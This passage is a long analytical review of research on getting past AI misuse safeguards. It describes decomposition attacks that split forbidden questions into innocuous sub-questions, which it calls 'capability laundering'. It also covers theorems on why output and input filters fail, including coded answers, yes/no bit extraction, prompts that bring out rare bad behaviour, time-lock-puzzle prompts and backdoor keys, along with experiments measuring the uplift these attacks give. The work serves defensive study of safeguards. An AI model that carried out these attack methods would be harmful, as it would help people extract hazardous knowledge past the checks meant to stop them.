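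t = ε / (largest expected leakage from any single answer)

If even the most revealing answer leaks less than ε, the system always answers. Otherwise, it returns blanks often enough to keep the average leakage at or below ε. This assumes that the blanks reveal nothing, which is plausible only because they come at random. If Anna's assistant went silent only when she named the right town, she could identify the town from its silence.

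This mechanism makes the service much less useful to honest users. If the most revealing answer leaks 1.15 and the provider wants to leak no more than 0.1 per question, *t* is about 0.087, and the system answers roughly one question in 11. To keep the total leak from six questions below 0.1, it could answer only one in 69, even if the dependence term is zero. Blanks are useless to an honest user, so the expected value of the service falls to the same fraction of what it was, for every kind of question to which the provider applies the mechanism.

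Random blanks are a crude tool, and a cleverer safeguard might do better. A second theorem limits how much better. For any mechanism that meets the limit ε, and any forbidden question, what an honest user can learn from an answer is at most the sum of:

- ε;
- whatever would still be unknown about the honest user's question to someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one;
- whatever the answer tells an attacker about permitted conclusions.

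The proof limits the information an answer gives the honest user to the sum of two amounts. The first is the information it gives about the forbidden question, and the second is any further information it gives about the honest question. The mechanism caps the part of the first amount that concerns forbidden conclusions at ε, and the rest concerns permitted conclusions. The second amount can't exceed what was still unknown about the honest question.

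The loss of usefulness therefore depends on how much the honest and forbidden questions overlap. Anna's uncle wants a cake recipe, which has nothing to do with where her party is, so the theorem barely limits how useful his answer can be. Her cousin needs to know where to deliver the chairs, which is the forbidden question itself, so withholding the location leaves nothing useful to tell the cousin. No mechanism can tell the cousin the town and keep it from Anna unless it can distinguish between them.

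The comparison with privacy is less favourable when it comes to usefulness. A medical researcher using a protected dataset wants an average over thousands of patients, which hardly depends on any one of them, so noise can hide the individual without changing the average much. But a toxicologist may want the same fact as a poisoner. Glukhov and colleagues say that proper defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". Their theorem supports this for dual-use questions, but it doesn't show that a model has to become less useful for everything else.

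Nobody could run this mechanism on a commercial model as it stands. The provider would need a list of all the forbidden questions, the range of beliefs attackers might hold, and the largest leakage any possible prompt could cause. The guarantee also covers only *k* questions per attacker, and someone with ten accounts could ask *k* on each. The theorems are more useful as a test for proposed defences. A provider who claims to stop inferential adversaries must either make the model less useful to honest users who need the same facts or use information other than the text of the request, such as who the user is.

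### Small models questioning a larger one

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* also reports an experiment on the attack, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues kept only the questions that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged unsafe, so asking any of them directly would have set off the filter. This left 35 questions in biology and 64 in chemistry.

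The target was Llama 3.1 70B. Llama Guard checked its inputs and outputs, and a second classifier screened the inputs for jailbreaks. The attackers were two much smaller models: Mistral 7B, which had no safety training, and Llama 3.1 8B, which was safety-trained.

The attack ran automatically. The small model read the forbidden question and wrote three narrower questions that might help to answer it. It sent these to the target and added whatever was relevant in the replies to its notes. It then wrote three more questions based on the notes. After the second round, it used its notes to choose among the four options. Glukhov and colleagues ran the attack five times on each question, excluding those for which the small model was already nearly certain of an answer.

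For comparison, they used PAIR, a well-known jailbreaking method in which one model writes a prompt and keeps revising it based on the target's responses until it works. The table gives the average leakage, with its standard error, and the average number of filter flags per attack of about six exchanges. The standard error indicates how far chance might have moved the average leakage.

| Attack | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
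|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

As a rough guide, for an attacker who started with a pure guess, 25% sure of the right answer, a leakage of 0.95 would mean becoming about 81% sure, and a leakage of 0.43 would mean becoming about 55% sure. The actual starting beliefs varied, so the averages can't be converted directly into probabilities.

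Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, and three of the differences are statistically significant. The fourth, for Mistral on chemistry, could easily be chance (p = 0.32). Decomposition also triggered fewer flags. When Llama used it on the biology questions, the filters raised about one flag for every 33 attacks, or roughly 200 exchanges. A provider that banned users after several flags would have taken a long time to notice the attacks.

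Glukhov and colleagues suspect that PAIR did worse because its two aims conflict. Its prompt has to disguise the forbidden question well enough to pass the filters, yet keep it clear enough to get a usable answer. The decomposition attack has nothing to disguise, and the attacker can learn something from every reply.

The experiment is good evidence that a filter can block a question and still let through much of what is needed to answer it. It is weaker evidence about how much the large model contributed, because it had no control in which the small model answered its own narrower questions. Working through a problem in steps often improves a model's answers, so some of the measured leakage may be knowledge that the attacker already had. The experiment also had no comparison with a search engine, which would have been better evidence about uplift. The models date from 2024, and the samples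 are small.

### Hard pieces and hard assembly

The equation w = S(e₁, …, eₙ) is true of any text, so it proves less than it seems to. Every dangerous document consists of letters, which any useful model must be free to write. But as Glukhov and colleagues point out, someone who asks for the right letters in the right order must already have the document, so they learn nothing from the answers and the leakage is zero. At the other extreme, someone could learn a great deal from the whole document, but the filter blocks it.

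A decomposition attack has to split a task into pieces that are large enough to teach the attacker something but ordinary enough for the provider to permit. Compositionality doesn't guarantee that such pieces exist. That depends on the task and on how much the attacker can do alone.

The attack works best when the pieces are hard to obtain and easy to put together. A multiple-choice question is close to ideal, since the attacker only has to collect facts and pick one of four options. The experiment tested this kind of task, which is another reason to be cautious about it. Similarly, someone could have a confidential letter translated one sentence at a time in separate conversations, and putting the sentences back in order would take no skill. Much ordinary software can also be split this way, because programmers deliberately write it as separate components with clear connections, and can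 run the result at once to see if it works. *Position* mentions two 2023 studies, by Roy and colleagues and by Begou and colleagues, that produced phishing attacks cheaply and quickly by essentially the same method.

In other tasks, most of the difficulty is in putting the answers together. A model may freely explain which woods violin makers use, how hide glue behaves and what goes into a varnish, but a beginner with all these answers still can't make a good violin. The beginner has no practice and doesn't know which facts matter for a particular piece of wood, or what has gone wrong when the instrument sounds dull. Small errors also accumulate. If a procedure has 20 steps and the attacker gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds only about 36% of the time, and the attacker can't tell from the separate answers which step failed.

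An attacker can also ask the model for help with assembly, but these requests are harder to disguise. To find out why a procedure failed, the attacker usually has to describe it, which gives the filter much of the context that the separate questions left out. The novice in OpenAI's biological threat model would have to ask many questions like this.

The argument also fails if the task has an essential piece with no harmless use, because the filter can block that piece. The attacker may break it into smaller pieces, but the smaller they are, the more of the structure the attacker has to supply. A stricter filter therefore makes the attack require more expertise. It also blocks larger and more ordinary pieces that honest users want, which is a practical form of the trade-off in the theorems.

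However, a model can help the attacker supply the structure. In the experiment by Glukhov and colleagues, small models worked out what to ask about questions they couldn't reliably answer. Identifying which facts would help is often easier than supplying them. Later and larger experiments also give this work to a model. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses one component to split the task and another to combine the answers, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) does the same for 600 harmful goals, with five neutral questions for each.

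An attacker who relies on a second model in this way needs one that will comply, most likely an open-weight model without working refusals. It must be able to split the task and assemble the result, but lack some of the knowledge needed in between, since otherwise the attacker would have no reason to query the guarded model. The attack therefore adds most when the guarded model has much more knowledge and the freely available one is already competent at planning. As open-weight models improve, they get better at assembling the pieces but can also supply more of them, so the attacker has less reason to query the guarded model.

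## Can it be proved that every output filter fails?

In a decomposition attack, no forbidden text ever reaches the filter. Five mathematical results published between 2023 and 2025 suggest that a filter can't catch every forbidden text that does reach it, and several newer theorems extend them. They make a strong case against claim (a), that no way around the safeguard exists. But each depends on its own assumptions about the filter, the model or the user, and none covers every kind of filter or shows what resources an attack would take.

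### Judging a program by its text

Some of what providers want to block is software, and a filter that reads a program has to predict what the program will do. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits such predictions. The theorem concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, which have unlimited time and memory. According to the theorem, if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can read an arbitrary program and always tell correctly whether it has that property.

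The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a new program that takes any program's text, checks whether that program would finish when given its own text, and then runs forever if it would and stops if it wouldn't. Given its own text, the new program would finish if and only if it did not finish, which is impossible.

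Now suppose someone had a perfect checker for programs that delete the user's photos. To find out whether some program M finishes, they could write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M, with no access to the photos.
2. Delete the photos.

The new program deletes the photos only if M finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no such checker can exist. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the same construction for programs that harm humans.

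Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter on inputs or outputs can judge every program correctly. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) identify which policies a filter can enforce exactly, blocking every forbidden output and passing every permitted one. For a model that could produce any finite text, they prove that such a filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always tell whether a text violates it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable. But no algorithm can always tell whether a program deletes photos, so any filter that blocks all programs that do must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

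Real models have a maximum answer length, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to them. The number of possible answers is then finite, and a table listing the right verdict for each one would be an exact filter. For answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would need about 10^4,699 entries. Nobody could build it, but the theorem doesn't rule out an exact filter that needs fewer resources.

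It often helps to ask a narrower question. We can decide whether a program deletes photos within its first million steps by running it for that many steps in a sealed environment and watching. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proving things about a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions, and engineers have proved a whole operating-system kernel correct. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that because no method can check every model, developers should build the guarantee of alignment into the architecture, along with a guarantee that the model always stops.

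Another option is to control actions. An operating system that intercepts every delete command can protect the photos perfectly without predicting anything. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact, as long as someone has listed the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can detect and stop each one. This could work well for an AI agent that runs programs on the provider's own machines. It doesn't help if the user runs the program elsewhere, because the provider must then judge the text before handing it over.

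Rice's theorem also has little bearing on recipes or laboratory procedures, which people carry out. Amer and colleagues extend it only to an idealised recipient of instructions, who executes any encoded program exactly and has unlimited time and memory.

### A code the filter does not know

Real answers are bounded, so Glukhov and colleagues also looked for a result that would hold for bounded answers. Suppose Anna asks her family's assistant where her surprise party will be, and tells it to answer in a code where "Cream the butter first" stands for one of the towns. A filter without the code can detect only baking advice in the answer.

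Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes.
- If a text is forbidden, its coded version is equally forbidden for a user who can decode it.
- The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which codes the user has.

It follows that the set of permitted texts either is empty or contains every text up to the length limit.

To see why, suppose that text A is permitted and text B is forbidden. Some reversible code swaps A and B and leaves all other texts alone. When the model outputs A, it may have composed B and encoded it for a user who can decode it. By the second assumption, A would then be forbidden, which contradicts the supposition that it is permitted. So under these assumptions, either every text is permitted or every text is forbidden.

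The proof treats an answer that *may* be a coded message as if it were one. By that standard even "I am unable to answer" is forbidden, since some code turns it into a forbidden text. The same is true of any other text, so the provider would have to either forbid everything or permit everything. It can't forbid everything, because a filter needs at least one permitted text to send in place of forbidden ones. That seems a better reason to doubt the proof's assumptions than to give up on filters. An answer can reveal a secret only if the model would have answered differently had the secret been different. If the assistant sends the same refusal whatever Anna asks, she learns nothing about the party, and the leakage measure described earlier would be zero.

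Unless someone planted the code in the model during training, the user must also describe it in the prompt, where an input filter can read it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to "global" filters, which consider the prompt and the answer together, but add that a prompt can describe the code as a program, so Rice's theorem applies again. However, a provider doesn't have to understand every program. It could refuse to encode answers in any way its filter can't decode, though this would block some programmers with honest reasons for asking.

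### Extracting a text through yes-or-no answers

Glukhov and colleagues then consider a provider that allows only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no". Computers commonly store the letter H as 01001000. In eight separate conversations, a user could ask whether each digit in turn is a 1. The answers would be no, yes, no, no, yes, no, no, no, and the user could look up the letter in a standard table. Repeating this for every letter would extract any text the model can compose. A system that can only say "yes" or refuse is also vulnerable, because a refusal counts as a second output. Only a system that gives everyone the same reply would be safe from this attack.

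The arithmetic is sound. An answer chosen from *m* possibilities can convey up to log₂ *m* bits, so a yes-or-no answer can convey one bit, and an answer chosen from 256 possibilities can convey eight, enough for one character. Restricting the outputs therefore slows the extraction but doesn't stop it. A text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 yes-or-no answers.

The attack is hard for the model to carry out, however. Before each answer, the model has to work out the forbidden text, and it must arrive at the same version every time, or the user will mix digits from different texts. Glukhov and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this but thought that later models with better coding tools might succeed.

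A bigger obstacle is that all 8,000 requests must refer to the forbidden text in some way. The argument depends on input filters being too weak to detect this, and a provider that reviews accounts would have 8,000 chances to notice it. The attack requires less knowledge from the user than mosaic prompts do, but its requests are more conspicuous. The attack is still a good argument against relying on output filters alone.

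### Drawing out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model itself rather than a filter. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Imagine a model that has learned from the conversations of rude and polite waiters. After training, it almost always writes like a polite waiter, and α, the weight of the rude one, is one in a million. A prompt changes these weights, because the model continues the text in whichever style fits it best:

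odds of rude to polite = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

If the prompt consists of remarks that a rude waiter would make but a polite one would not, the second fraction grows with every sentence. Wolf and colleagues assume that when the sentences come from the rude component, the logarithm of this fraction grows on average by more than β per sentence. The odds then typically grow by a factor of at least e^β per sentence.

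To state the theorem, they score each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good). They assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. For any small tolerance ε, they prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that its length in sentences need be only:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

With β = 2 and ε = 0.1, nine sentences are enough to bring out the one-in-a-million rude waiter. If further training makes rudeness another million times rarer, 16 sentences are still enough. Training that reduces an unwanted behaviour without removing it therefore gives little protection against prompts of this kind.

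Other common measures also raise the bound without removing it. If the developer precedes the user's prompt with instructions to behave well, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. Choosing the best-behaved of *n* answers adds log(*n*)/β sentences to the required length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the polite waiter, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

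Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using agreeableness as the behaviour. They couldn't isolate a bad component inside the model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable. From their measurements, they predicted that a prompt of about three sentences would change the model's behaviour, and it did change at around that length. The default safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. They estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version with only pretraining. From this they conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

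The theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, and a disagreeable sentence is far from a correct dangerous procedure. It also depends on the well-behaved and bad components staying distinguishable. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to break off harmful answers and refuse, which in effect taught the well-behaved component to expect harmful openings. Such openings would then be weaker evidence for the bad component, which should lower β and lengthen the required prompt. A separate filter could also block the prompt or the answer, so the theorem is evidence against relying on refusal training alone.

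Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove a broader result without assuming a mixture. Networks built like GPT models are almost always surjective, which means that every possible output has some input that produces it. The exceptions are so rare that a partly random training process would almost certainly avoid them, so training can't make an output strictly impossible. But the inputs in this theorem are lists of real numbers, and typed words correspond to only a small selection of those. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it efficiently, and a model's security depends on how long that search takes.

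### Filters with less computing power than the model

Providers want their filters to be fast and cheap. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models it might protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether an attacker could always exploit this difference. A filter as capable as the model would be expensive. They add that a developer who had one could use it in place of the model, but would still have to make sure the filter was safe.

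Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing to solve. For a small example, start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77:

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. For a product of two very large primes, cryptographers assume that anyone who doesn't know the primes must do the squarings one after another, even with many computers. Researchers have since built time-lock puzzles on other mathematical problems, so the idea doesn't depend entirely on factoring being hard.

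In the proof, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. After further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. The attacker gives these digits to a program that writes ordinary questions and uses random digits to choose each next word. The resulting prompt looks like an ordinary question. The model in the proof can recover the digits from the choice of words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

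The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any such source there is a model, and a way of generating harmful prompts for it, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The theorem shows that *some* model has this weakness, one built to look for puzzles hidden in a user's choice of words. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as applying to any filter-based system. Ball and colleagues admit that the model may be contrived. Their main defence is that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model. This is a good argument for their recommendation that auditors get access to a model's internals. It has less force for a developer who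 knows how its own model was trained.

They also point out that attackers sometimes exploit flaws that look artificial. In 2016, an attacker used a seemingly contrived flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, to steal more than $60 million. A simple form of the weakness already exists. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 could read encoded requests that a weaker model usually could not, and a small filter may also be unable to read them.

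Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, the filter fails even if it has more computing power than the model, as long as it can't break the encryption. This result would matter if someone had planted a backdoor in the model during training.

Their theorem on output filters also covers filters more powerful than the model. For any model, they construct another whose answers count as harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them apart from the original model's. The answers contain hidden time-lock puzzles, and the definition of harm depends on the solutions. Solving the puzzles takes exponentially longer than running the model.

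Few answers that providers want to block are harmful in such an obscure way. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. A cake recipe is easy to recognise, so this theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches one. The theorem is more relevant to advice whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain customers.

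A revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that spending on safety "must match or exceed" spending on capability. The theorems don't establish this. They show that a filter that uses much less computing than the model it checks can't be guaranteed to work for every model, but they don't show how much computing a useful filter needs for a particular model.

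Some defences rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that no such defence can be continuous, preserve the model's usefulness and make every output strictly safe. Roughly, if you turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one by tiny steps, you reach a prompt right at the boundary, which is not strictly safe. A defence that leaves harmless prompts alone, and never treats two nearly identical prompts very differently, must leave that prompt alone too. Under stronger assumptions, some clearly unsafe prompts also get through. A filter that blocks prompts past a certain point isn't continuous, so this proof doesn't cover it, but they also prove parallel results that don't need continuity. They don't rule out safer training, changes to the model's architecture or defences that give up some usefulness.

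### Reading the model's activations

Glukhov and colleagues consider only filters that read inputs and outputs, and Ball and colleagues assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. But Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers on their models' activations. In the time-lock proof, the filter fails because it has too little compute to repeat the model's work. A classifier that reads activations doesn't have to repeat that work, because once the model has deciphered the hidden request and started to act on it, its activations should contain some trace of the request. Reading them takes little extra compute.

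*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes one such method, which is meant to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using only the activations from a single pass through the model, with no extra training. It labels the prompts but doesn't test whether a jailbreak would have worked.

These classifiers fall outside the scope of the proofs, but that doesn't make them reliable. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could establish a guarantee for them, and an attacker can search for prompts that mislead both the classifier and the model. Experiments are needed to determine whether the classifiers work well enough.

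### Undecidable but useful: the case of malware

Computer security has had a similar impossibility result since the 1980s, when Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. Antivirus software is still useful. It scans for fragments of known malware, runs suspicious programs briefly in a sealed environment and monitors what programs do on the user's computer. It misses some malware and blocks some harmless software, and its makers update it when they find new malware.

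Amer and colleagues explain why this is consistent with the theory. Suppose a model produces each output with a fixed probability. Then for any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that. The filter passes a long enough list of the most common permitted texts and blocks everything else. It may be hard to identify the texts that belong on the list, but undecidability does not stop the average error from being made as small as one likes.

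However, a filter's average error rate can mislead when someone is looking for its errors. Suppose that one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and that attackers succeed half the time. Their successes would barely raise the average error rate, but a service with ten million uses a day would still have 50 successful attacks daily. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker, instead of requiring that a system never produce a certain output. This moves the question from claim (a) to claims (b) and (c).

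The comparison with malware is not entirely reassuring for AI providers, because an updated scanner can still protect other computers after one is infected, whereas someone who has extracted a dangerous answer from a model can keep it. But providers also have an advantage, because malware authors can test their programs in private against copies of popular scanners. Someone trying to jailbreak a model that runs only on the provider's servers usually has to test the jailbreak there, and each failed attempt can count as evidence against the account. This helps only if the provider can link the attempts to one person, and another theorem covers users whose attempts it can't link.

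## How much do such combinations achieve in experiments?

The proofs don't show how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task. Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure this, usually by letting a weak model that doesn't refuse harmful requests ask questions of a stronger model that does. The gain was large in some experiments and zero in others, and it depended at least as much on the weak model as on the strong one.

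### Hard but harmless, easy but harmful

In a mosaic prompt, every piece of the task is harmless. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, pointed out that a split task can also include a harmful piece, as long as that piece is easy enough for the weak model. Similarly, a forger with bad handwriting could leave all the difficult work to a calligrapher by ordering an honest diploma and then changing only the name.

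In the main experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, wrote a secure program, and a weak model edited it to add the flaw. With Meta's Llama 2 70B as the editor, this method succeeded on 43% of 300 tasks. Llama alone never got above 3.3%, even when it went through the same two steps. Opus alone scored zero because it nearly always refused.

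No other pair gained as much. Mistral 7B succeeded on 24% of the tasks alone and 50% with Opus. Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31%, and Llama 2 13B went from 0% to 4%. The choice of guarded model made less difference. When Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the family, wrote the programs for Llama 2 70B, the success rate was still 39%.

Claude 3 Opus also wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 judged the results, because expert grading of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. In a smaller experiment with image generators, the researchers instead labelled the images by hand, without knowing which method had produced each one. Combining two generators produced the intended nude images in 30% of attempts at unrealistic scenes, compared with at most 2% for either generator alone.

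### Tasks that can show uplift

A high success rate doesn't show uplift if the attacker could have got the same result more simply. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, note that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published. An attacker could just ask them. Brown and colleagues therefore measure the difference that the guarded model makes:

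uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

A test can show uplift from splitting a task only if the weak model fails alone and the strong model refuses when asked directly. Most older tests don't meet both conditions. The tasks in standard jailbreak tests are too easy. On the parts of one such test that cover cybercrime and chemical and biological harm, most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak. Tests of hazardous knowledge are harder, but models rarely refuse the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from which Glukhov and colleagues drew their questions. When Brown and colleagues tried splitting those questions, the strong model's help was less useful than its direct answer. The leakage that Glukhov and colleagues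 measured is therefore evidence about getting past a separate filter, but little evidence about uplift from a model that relies on its own refusals.

To build a better test, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the Proxy's questions to be more harmful. They kept a question only if:

- three strong models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer;
- a safety-trained Claude model refused it;
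- weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

Of the generated biology questions, 4,042 passed the first filter and 1,227 of those passed the second. At the end, 50 remained, about 1% of the total. The attacker's model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. It could query the guarded model up to 12 times per question. The table shows the share of correct answers. The ranges cover four jailbreaking methods and two versions of the decomposition attack.

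| Guarded model | Asked directly | Jailbreaks | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 1–19% | 45–51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 21–47% | 42–46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 53–67% | 53–66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 86–89% | 79–82% |

On GPT-5, three of the four jailbreaks scored between 13% and 19%, and the fourth did no better than asking directly. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options, but a method can score lower because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Only decomposition beat guessing. On the other models in the table, the best jailbreak did at least as well as decomposition, so decomposition had a clear advantage only where the jailbreaks mostly failed.

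GPT-5's answers accounted for only about 20 percentage points of the rise from 1% to 51%. In a control, Qwen split the questions and answered all the parts itself, and it got 28% to 33% right. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the narrower questions, so an attacker who wrote better ones might have gained more. The 51% score came from a version of Qwen that Brown and colleagues had trained on 700 harmless examples to split questions.

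The test had only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points. The answer key came from agreement between models, and no expert checked it. The multiple-choice format again suited the attack. On 15 cybersecurity questions, the uplift was smaller, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of them.

### Planning the attack and putting it together

In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on complete tasks. An open-weight model with its refusals removed, the "orchestrator", works on the task on the attacker's own computer. When it gets stuck, it sends a narrow technical question to a guarded model, using a new session each time, then tries out the answer and continues. They call this "capability laundering".

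Their cybersecurity tests count a task only if the guarded model can solve it but refuses it under a strict safety policy, and the orchestrator fails it three times with the same tools but no help. On CyBench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, 14 tasks qualified with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the orchestrator and GPT-5.5 as the guarded model. Gemma solved eight of them once it could ask for help. The smaller Gemma 4 12B solved two of its 21 qualifying tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the guarded model, the larger Gemma solved seven of nine and the smaller solved four of 15. On BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software, the larger Gemma solved three of nine with GPT-5.5. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which is about the same size, solved none of 22.

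One BountyBench task shows why similar models performed so differently. Gemma solved it with three questions, testing each answer before moving on. Muse used as many as 27 questions in one attempt, many of them about files that only Muse could open and others about facts it had already received. Both models could get the information they needed, but Muse couldn't combine it into a solution.

The success rates are weaker evidence about today's safeguards than they appear, because the refusals came from a policy that the researchers had added to the prompt. Without it, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench puzzles when asked directly, and Opus 4.8 solved 25, so an attacker wouldn't need a workaround for those. The experiment is better evidence of how much a stricter policy would achieve, which is less than a provider might hope.

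Luck may also explain some of the successes. If an orchestrator can solve a certain puzzle one time in five without help, it has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, which would put the puzzle on the list. It then has a 49% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in three more attempts, still without help. A second unaided run on the selected puzzles would have shown how much luck contributed.

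In biology, Russinovich and colleagues compared written answers for eight steps of a hypothetical attack. Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, scored them out of 100 using an expert's criteria. Gemma 4 31B averaged 62 alone, 75 with instructions for breaking down the task and information about the scoring criteria, and 83 when it could also consult GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Consulting the guarded models added eight points, fewer than the 13 added by the instructions and criteria. Grok had also helped produce some of the answers it scored, and a higher score doesn't show that anyone could carry out the steps described.

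Help from the guarded models raised scores most on steps that overlap with ordinary biology. It added little or nothing on the steps most closely tied to weapons, where OpenAI's classifiers blocked more of the questions. One would expect this if some essential pieces have no harmless use.

Combining the results of split tasks can be much easier with AI agents, which use software tools as well as writing text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company's computer systems, such as stealing data or falsifying records. GPT-4o split each task into about six subtasks, and the researchers cleared the agent's conversation history after each one. But the agent's changes to the systems remained, so if one subtask left a file behind, the next could use it, and nobody had to combine the answers afterwards.

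The table shows how often each agent refused and how often it completed the whole harmful task. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks.

| Agent | Whole task: refused | Whole task: completed | Split task: refused | Split task: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0% | 9% | 64% |
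| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 3% | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 0% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 0% | 15% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 16% | 2% | 32% |

About three-quarters of the success checks were automatic tests of the systems, such as whether a certain database row existed, which makes the completion rates more reliable than a model's opinion of a text. When agents failed at a split task, it was usually because they made a mistake, such as a malformed command, and not because they refused.

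DecompBench is good evidence that splitting a task gets past refusals, but much weaker evidence that it lets attackers do more than they otherwise could. Its only unguarded baseline is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed, which completed none of the whole tasks. Attackers have better options, because GLM-5.3 is itself an open-weight model and they could remove its refusals and give it the whole task. Kothamasu and colleagues did not test this. Splitting also makes a task simpler for the agent, and GPT-4o had already done the planning, so not all of the increase comes from avoiding refusals.

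### Training on harmless answers

All of these attacks require the attacker to return to the guarded model for every new task, which gives the provider a chance to close the account. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, tested a way to avoid this. The attacker asks the guarded model thousands of harmless questions from a field close to the forbidden one, fine-tunes an open-weight model on the answers, and from then on needs only the open-weight model.

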